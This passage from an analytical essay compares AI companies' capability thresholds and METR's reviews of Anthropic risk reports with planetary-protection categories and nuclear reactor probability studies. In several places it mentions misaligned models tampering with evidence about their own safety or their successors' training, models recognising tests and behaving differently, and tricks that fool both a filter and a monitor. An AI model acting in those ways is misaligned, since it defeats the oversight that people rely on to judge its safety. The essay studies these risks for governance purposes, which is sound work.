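By summer it was less clear whether Anthropic's models were still below its "early warning threshold". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A threshold is supposed to give a warning before the danger is great, so a model can cross it while the risk is still low. A company therefore can't use a low estimate of risk to show that its model is below the threshold.

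If a model crosses a capability threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour. It also plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour regularly and improve its attempts to break its own safeguards. An outside reviewer must examine the risk report if Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge the conclusion.

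Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go much further. They say developers should be able to make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe. Developers should also restrict insiders, including the chief executive, and allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic itself promises to delay development until it can make such an argument, but only if it has a clear lead over its competitors. If all the competitors with similar models have strong safety measures, it promises to match them and to delay if necessary. In other situations it says it would strongly consider a pause, so crossing the threshold does not automatically stop development.

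### How the parts compare with COSPAR's

Like a COSPAR mission category, a capability threshold replaces a probability calculation with a classification and a set of duties.

| COSPAR's policy | AI frameworks | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Target body | Model capability | Developers can change a model's abilities after testing it |
| Mission type, such as orbiter or lander | Form of deployment, such as internal use or public release | A model can do harm before its release |
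| Category duties | Required safeguards | Some developers now ask for an argument instead of a fixed list |
| An international committee sets the categories | Developers mostly set their own thresholds | A developer can revise its thresholds alone |

A model's measured ability depends on how much effort testers put in, whereas a world's suitability for life stays the same even when scientists misjudge it, as they did with Europa. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or generating several answers and keeping the best, though it thought the error was probably small. Users also keep finding new techniques and connecting models to new tools, so a model that was below a threshold when it was tested may not stay below it.

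The match between deployment and mission type works fairly well for misuse. Anthropic's 2024 rules, for example, allowed different safeguards for models available to everyone and for those limited to trusted users. The match works badly for misalignment, because Anthropic expects that danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Unlike a lander, which can't contaminate Mars while it is still in the clean room, a misaligned model could do serious damage before anyone outside the company knows about it.

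Safeguards also differ from category duties. COSPAR replaced probability calculations with fixed duties, such as a spore limit for Mars landers. Anthropic used to give its staff lists of controls for future models, but it came to consider them "overly rigid" and now asks for a case-by-case argument that the risk is under control. COSPAR has lately made a similar change by letting missions tailor their controls. An argument can fit a model nobody foresaw, but outsiders will find it much harder to check than a spore count.

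Even a fixed duty protects people only if somebody carries it out. Anthropic correctly decided that its models needed bioweapon filters, and in May 2025 it deployed its first models with special biological safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors over the next eleven months. Anthropic itself disclosed the failure in its August 2026 risk report.

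The most important difference is who makes the rules. COSPAR took most of its guidelines from NASA, but scientists from other countries had to agree before the international policy changed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and another senior employee make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

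This arrangement allows quick revision, which is valuable when the technology changes every month. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, while NASA and COSPAR took about three years to get from the 1981 draft to the new categories. However, the people who set the threshold also bear the cost of crossing it. Companies can also set different thresholds, so the same model might need strict safeguards at one company and not at another.

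### Deriving a capability threshold from an acceptable risk

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended that companies set a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. This was meant to make the choice of capability thresholds less arbitrary. A risk threshold is a limit on how much risk is acceptable, for example that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because estimates of risk are unreliable. They thought regulators had the most legitimacy to decide what risk is acceptable.

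Here is how this might work, with invented numbers. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs over $10 billion. If 20 criminal groups would attempt one, the model may raise each group's chance of success by about

0.01 / 20 = 0.0005

or 1 in 2,000. Experts then judge which score on a hacking test corresponds to an increase of that size, and this score becomes the capability threshold. Above it, the company needs safeguards. If these keep nine out of ten groups from using the model, only two groups are left, and the model may raise each one's chance by 1 in 200.

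But if 100 groups would attempt an attack, the limit without safeguards falls to 1 in 10,000 for each group, so the capability threshold has to be lower. Both the number of groups and the link between test scores and real attacks are guesses. The resulting threshold is no more precise than one chosen by intuition, but people can see which guesses to dispute. They can also change the threshold when they learn more, without reconsidering how much risk to accept.

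SaferAI developed the idea in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). A company first sets its risk tolerance and then chooses pairs of measurable limits, one for a sign of danger, such as a test score, and one for the strength of the safeguards. If a model exceeds the first limit, its safeguards have to reach the second, so that the remaining risk stays within the tolerance. The second limit specifies how good the safeguards must be, which fills a gap that the critic of OpenAI's framework had noticed.

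A company that skips all this still accepts some level of risk. Suppose its tests suggest that a model is below a threshold, but there is a 5 per cent chance that they missed the ability. Suppose also that a model with the ability and no safeguards would have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. If the company releases the model without safeguards, it accepts a yearly risk of at least

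0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

It accepts this 1 in 1,000 chance even if nobody writes the number down, much as the spore limits for Mars landers imply a value of Pg. Someone who finds the figure too high can ask for better tests, a lower threshold or safeguards on every model, while someone who thinks the catastrophe is far less likely can argue that the threshold is too strict.

### METR's check on a "low" risk

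When Anthropic introduced risk reports, it said they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but its headline ratings are in words. In August 2026 it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with eight main claims. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably could not do much harm without being noticed. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. If one did, Anthropic thinks its precautions would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

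Readers who take these words in their ordinary sense can reach quite different totals. One reader might put the three chances that something is wrong at 20, 5 and 40 per cent, which gives a risk of 0.4 per cent from this route. Another might put them at 10, 1 and 30 per cent, which gives 0.03 per cent, about 13 times lower. Both readers multiply chances that are probably linked, since a model that is good at acting covertly is also harder to stop.

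Four lines of evidence support the claim about undetected misalignment: Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, its examination of how it trained the current models, and its tests of how those models behave. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each line of evidence is three times as likely to appear if it isn't. The chance of misalignment falls to about 1 per cent if the four lines are independent, but only to 25 per cent if a shared flaw makes them worth no more than one of them together. Anthropic lists one possible flaw of this kind, that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

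METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

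METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This matters because a reassuring result is weak evidence of low risk if a dangerous model would have produced it too. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is high, and that a report would be reassuring 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low. If it would also be reassuring 60 per cent of the time when the risk is high, a reassuring report lowers the reader's estimate only from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent. If it would be reassuring only 5 per cent of the time when the risk is high, the estimate falls to about 0.6 per cent.

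A reviewer can check a verbal rating without turning it into a number by asking what the evidence would have looked like if the rating were wrong. METR's answer also shows how long the rating is likely to last. Anthropic's policy allows a safety argument to rest heavily on limited capability while the danger is only plausible, but Anthropic expects developers to need other arguments as the danger becomes harder to rule out. If the risk is low mainly because the model's capability is limited, the rating might not hold for the next model.

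The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, but removed nothing. Its feedback led to small changes in wording and method, but METR changed none of its conclusions.

Five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced that it would give some METR staff much greater access. METR published the results of a closer look in November, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR also reported that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

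*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had warned about this problem in September. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that companies' statements about risk are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra wanted evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists could judge both the companies and the evaluators. Protecting a secret recipe for training AI may be a good reason to withhold evidence, since publishing the recipe could speed up the progress that worries people. But withholding evidence means that outsiders have to take much of METR's judgement about automated research on trust, even though METR thought the July models might already have crossed a threshold there.

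## How far the planetary case resembles the AI case

People who look to history for lessons about AI rarely consider planetary protection. For example, RAND, an American research organization, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering.

The few writers who connect AI with space mostly discuss the Apollo quarantine. After the first Moon landing in 1969, NASA isolated the astronauts and their samples for 21 days in case they carried harmful organisms. Ray's *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11* describes this as the government working hard to prevent a "completely-hypothetical existential risk". A reader of the blog AI Impacts suggested the quarantine as a case study. Fisher's *The moments that could have accidentally ended humanity* covers both the quarantine and the danger of misaligned AI. It draws on Jonathan Wiener, a law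 scholar at Duke University, who argues that people neglect extreme risks partly because they have no memory of similar disasters and partly because nobody would be left to hold the culprits responsible.

NASA's *Putting the Ethics into Planetary Protection* reports a different comparison, made by Sherwood and several co-authors, who want the public to help decide how much risk of contaminating other worlds is acceptable, much as it already debates AI.

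These comparisons concern whether people take a danger seriously and who should decide about it. No published comparison seems to cover what the limits on forward contamination, or COSPAR's change from a probability to categories, might mean for AI, so the rest of this comparison goes beyond the published ones.

### Where the two problems are alike

Neither planetary contamination nor serious harm from AI has a record of past cases that a regulator could use to check an estimate of 1 in 1,000. Without such a record, a regulator also can't check whether categories are strict enough. The lack of precedent therefore favours categories only if it is easier to check that their requirements have been met than to check the probability, as it was when Mars landers had to meet a limit on spore counts.

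Both calculations also depend heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. For Mars it was Pg, the probability of growth. The nearest equivalents for AI are the chance that developers deploy systems that seek power and the chance that the resulting damage grows until people lose control. When one guess can change the result by several orders of magnitude, comparing the result with a limit is of little use, which is a reason to use categories instead. A regulator can sometimes keep a numerical limit by applying it to an earlier step, as COSPAR did with its hardware test for icy moons. An AI regulator could similarly limit the chance that someone steals a dangerous model, without estimating what the thief would do with it.

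Both fields combine experts' estimates with measurements in their calculations. Once NASA had chosen 10⁻⁶ for Pg, engineers multiplied it by a microbe count as though the two numbers were equally reliable. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, experts struggle to give informed judgements about AI unless they have some data to start from. This difficulty is a stronger argument against using a single pass-or-fail number than against estimating. Categories depend on expert judgement too, and a label such as "remote" doesn't show how unsure the experts were.

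The number of attempts matters in both cases as well. Suppose a government accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years and expects developers to release 200 advanced models. An equal share for each is

0.001 / 200 = 5 × 10⁻⁶

If developers release 1,000 models and each uses its full share of the allowed risk, the total risk is about five times what the government accepted. Sagan and Coleman made the opposite mistake. They expected far more landings on Mars than took place, so their limit was stricter than it needed to be. Competing AI companies seem more likely to release more models than forecast than to release fewer.

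An attempt is also harder to define for AI. Anthropic ran 133 million conversations without its bioweapon filters. If each had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a disaster, the chance of at least one would be about 12 per cent. This favours numerical estimates over categories, because somebody has to keep a running total of the risk, and a category puts the same duties on the thousandth model as on the first.

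### Why reactor regulators kept calculating

Nuclear power had some of the same problems, but its regulators moved towards probabilities while COSPAR moved away from them. As the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* explains, reactor safety originally depended on cautious designs, several layers of protection and a requirement that plants withstand certain accidents. In 1957 a government study estimated how much damage a large accident could do, but nobody then thought they could estimate its probability.

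The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 attempted both. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, directed it with Saul Levine, a government official. It took three years and cost $3 million, according to a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The team wanted to know how often a reactor core would melt and how many people the escaping radiation would harm. No commercial reactor had had such an accident, so the team broke the accident down into smaller failures. It used event trees, which start with one fault, such as a broken pipe, and trace what could happen next, and fault trees, which start with a failure and work back to its possible causes. If water can flow through either of two open valves, for example, both have to fail before the flow stops, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities of failure, provided the failures are independent.

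The team examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. The NRC then announced that someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident.

After the study was heavily criticized, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, considered the method sound but could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were sure that its stated uncertainty, a factor of 5, was too small. Data were sparse, some of the statistics were wrong, and the study had not dealt adequately with common causes, meaning events that disable several parts at once. But it also had not allowed for operators improvising during an accident, an omission that would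 make the estimate too high.

The treatment of control rods, which shut a reactor down, was especially bad. The team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts, so if the failures are independent, the answer is (10⁻⁴)³, or 10⁻¹². If all the rods fail in 1 per cent of the cases where one does, the answer is 10⁻⁶. The team took the square root of the product of these two numbers:

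√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The ordinary average of the two is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher. There was no good reason to prefer either method, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". Harrison and North had similarly objected to treating the fates of microbes on Mars as independent.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. The NRC's chairman told Congress that the commission no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable (Hendrie, 1979). But the commission kept the method and supported using it more widely. Its staff could still compare one accident sequence or design with another, as long as they didn't use the study's probabilities as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

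Tom Murley, who later ran the NRC's reactor office, recalled in another NRC history that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff". Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. The 1975 study had found that small leaks and human error contributed substantially to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The American Nuclear Society credits the study with identifying key weaknesses behind the accident, and this helped restore the study's reputation. The study later became a foundation of reactor regulation that takes probabilities into account.

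### What reactors had that Mars lacked

In 1978 the Space Science Board's committee objected to assigning probabilities to things that nobody understood. Lewis and colleagues gave similar advice that year. They wanted analysts to state the limits of their knowledge where data were inadequate, "without pressure to quantify" what they could not, though analysts could still set bounds. But Lewis and colleagues recommended more use of probabilistic methods, while the planetary committee wanted a different approach.

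The most likely reason is that much of a reactor consists of parts that people had used and tested elsewhere. Engineers had records for valves and pipes, although conditions in a reactor accident could be harsher. They even had some evidence about whole safety systems. During a test in Germany, for instance, operators found that a reactor's emergency shutdown system did not work. This was the only such failure in 659 reactor-years of experience. If the system stays broken for two weeks before a monthly test reveals it, the chance that it is broken when an emergency occurs is about

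(1 / 659) × (2 / 52) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵

That was four to five times higher than the study's estimate. One failure is weak evidence, but it gave critics a specific number to dispute. Nobody could check Pg this way without putting microbes on Mars.

Reactor experts had also seen many of the events they were judging. Lewis and colleagues compared them to horse-race bettors, whose odds match the results remarkably well over many races. The experts guessed only the chances of individual steps, not the overall chance of a core melt. Lewis and colleagues were more worried about steps that nobody had experienced, such as the failure of the steel vessel around the core. Pg was also an estimate of something nobody had experienced, but unlike the estimate for the vessel, it dominated the whole calculation.

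The calculation could be useful even when the total was unreliable. In one type of reactor, the largest source of core-melt risk in the study was a valve problem. Engineers could see that it mattered without knowing whether the total was right, and they soon dealt with it.

Experience did not end the arguments. An industry reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the study was most likely too pessimistic and could not be too optimistic by more than a factor of 4. The Union of Concerned Scientists has objected that reactor risk assessments assume fewer worker mistakes than plants experience, which can at least be checked by counting the mistakes. Nuclear regulators also kept fixed rules alongside the probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* explains that plants still need several different layers of protection, such as a containment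 building and emergency cooling pumps.

### Which parts of AI risk have comparable records

Some parts of AI risk resemble a reactor's components, while others are closer to Pg.

| Danger | Parts with useful records or tests | Parts that depend mainly on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor core melt | Valves, pipes and shutdown systems | Common causes and failure of the reactor vessel |
| Contamination of Mars | Spacecraft reliability, spore counts and heat sterilization | Growth on Mars |
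| Cybercrime using AI | Past attacks, financial losses and tests of hacking ability | How much a test score adds to real crime |
| Loss of control of AI | Tests of filters and monitors, and reports of their failures | Whether a model has hidden goals and whether people could contain the damage |

Cybercrime has the best data, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* explains that incident reports often omit the tools an attacker used, and databases of software flaws typically don't show whether AI helped. As more criminals use AI, it also becomes harder to know how much damage they would have done without it, because the record of cybercrime without AI is becoming less relevant. Reactor records don't have this problem, since each year of operation adds to them. Researchers may eventually need experiments in which some participants get AI and others don't.

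Safeguards are the closest match to valves and pumps. A company can test a filter thousands of times and record how often it goes down. Suppose a filter misses 1 dangerous request in 100, and a separate monitor misses 1 in 20. If the failures are independent, both safeguards miss

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

or 1 request in 2,000. But if half the requests that get past the filter use a trick that also always fools the monitor, and the monitor still misses 1 in 20 of the rest, the rate is

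0.01 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.005

which is about ten times higher. This is the control-rod problem again, and a company can investigate it by testing the safeguards together. It gets harder as a model grows, because five inputs have 10 pairs that might be linked and ten inputs have 45. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that most current models simply treat the inputs as independent.

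No comparable records exist for the most important steps in losing control of AI. The reactor example therefore supports using probabilities for safeguards and some kinds of misuse, but gives much less support to a limit on the total risk of an AI catastrophe.

### Where AI differs from Mars

New data about the planets mostly lowered the estimated danger, so NASA and COSPAR could drop the calculation without much fear of overlooking a hazard. AI systems, by contrast, keep gaining abilities, though this doesn't prove that the risk is rising, because safeguards may improve too. But METR agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk mainly because their capabilities were limited, and that reason will probably weaken as new models arrive.

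A record without accidents is also less reassuring for AI than for reactors. A reactor that has run safely for ten years will be much the same next year, but next year's AI model may be able to do things no earlier model could.

Europa, where evidence of an ocean brought back a probability limit, is probably a better precedent for AI than Mars. Rising AI capability is therefore a reason to keep estimating risk, even if companies use categories for daily decisions. It is also a reason to use categories that become stricter before anyone has proved the danger, as OpenAI's do when the company cannot rule out an ability.

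Measuring the water on Mars doesn't change how much is there, but an AI model may recognize a test and behave differently, and a developer may improve a model's score without making it safer. Criminals also change their methods when a safeguard blocks them, so an estimate based on last year's attacks may be out of date by the time officials use it. Some analysts use Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show how one event changes the probability of another. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that the arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop, so the network can't directly show an attacker and a defender responding to each other.

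Because an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, categories have an advantage over probabilities, but not the categories that AI companies mostly use. Those are capability thresholds, which depend on tests as much as probabilities do. COSPAR's categories depend on the target and the type of mission, neither of which changes when a mission is classified. An AI regulator could come closer to this by using facts such as how much computing power went into training a model, or whether the model can change a company's security systems. These facts are crude signs of danger, but a model can't alter them by behaving well during a test.

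A spacecraft also has a known target, whereas a general AI model can be put to many uses. On the same day, it might help an accountant repair a spreadsheet and help a criminal break into a hospital's computers.

To calculate one probability for such a model, an analyst would have to find every important route to harm. Lewis and colleagues thought that no list of accidents could be mathematically complete, even for a reactor. They wanted reasonable assurance that the missing accidents added little, and noted that since the study came out, nobody had found a new accident that doubled the total risk. Nobody can yet offer similar assurance about AI, because users keep finding new things to do with it. An overall estimate may therefore be too low because the analyst has missed some routes.

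This also favours categories. A developer could borrow COSPAR's rule for missions with several targets and choose safeguards according to a model's most dangerous plausible use. It could then apply the most burdensome safeguards only to conversations about dangerous subjects.

### When people could die

Contaminating Mars would mainly damage science, though it might also harm any native life, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill huge numbers of people. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Applying this principle requires at least a rough probability, so someone who calls an AI catastrophe unlikely still has to say whether they mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion.

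But higher stakes also make a numerical limit harder to use. Viking's limit was 10⁻⁴. If an AI catastrophe would be a million times worse than contaminating Mars, a proportionally lower limit for a model would be 10⁻¹⁰. No developer could show that a powerful model meets this limit, and a critic would find it almost as hard to show that the model doesn't.

According to The Regulatory Review's *The Future of Interplanetary Risk Regulation*, Wiener and Hamilton consider forward contamination, in which missions carry Earth life to other planets, much the greater risk at present, because Earth certainly has life and other planets may not. COSPAR uses numerical limits for some of that risk, but applies strict rules with no numerical limit to samples that might endanger Earth. The possibility of mass deaths from AI therefore favours strict rules, including outright bans, over a limit that developers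 could meet by arguing for a lower risk estimate.

The Apollo missions show how an agency can relax a strict rule. NASA originally planned to keep the returning astronauts inside their sealed capsule until a ship had lifted it from the ocean. Ray explains that the air inside could have become dangerously hot without venting, and that no ship's crane could safely lift the capsule with the crew aboard. NASA overruled the doubts of the government committee responsible for the quarantine and brought the astronauts out at sea in isolation suits. Opening the door let capsule air escape. Fisher's account emphasizes the astronauts' comfort more, but in both versions NASA gave more weight to a visible problem for three people than to an unlikely danger to everyone else. With a numerical limit, NASA would have had to estimate how much extra risk to Earth it was accepting when it opened the door.
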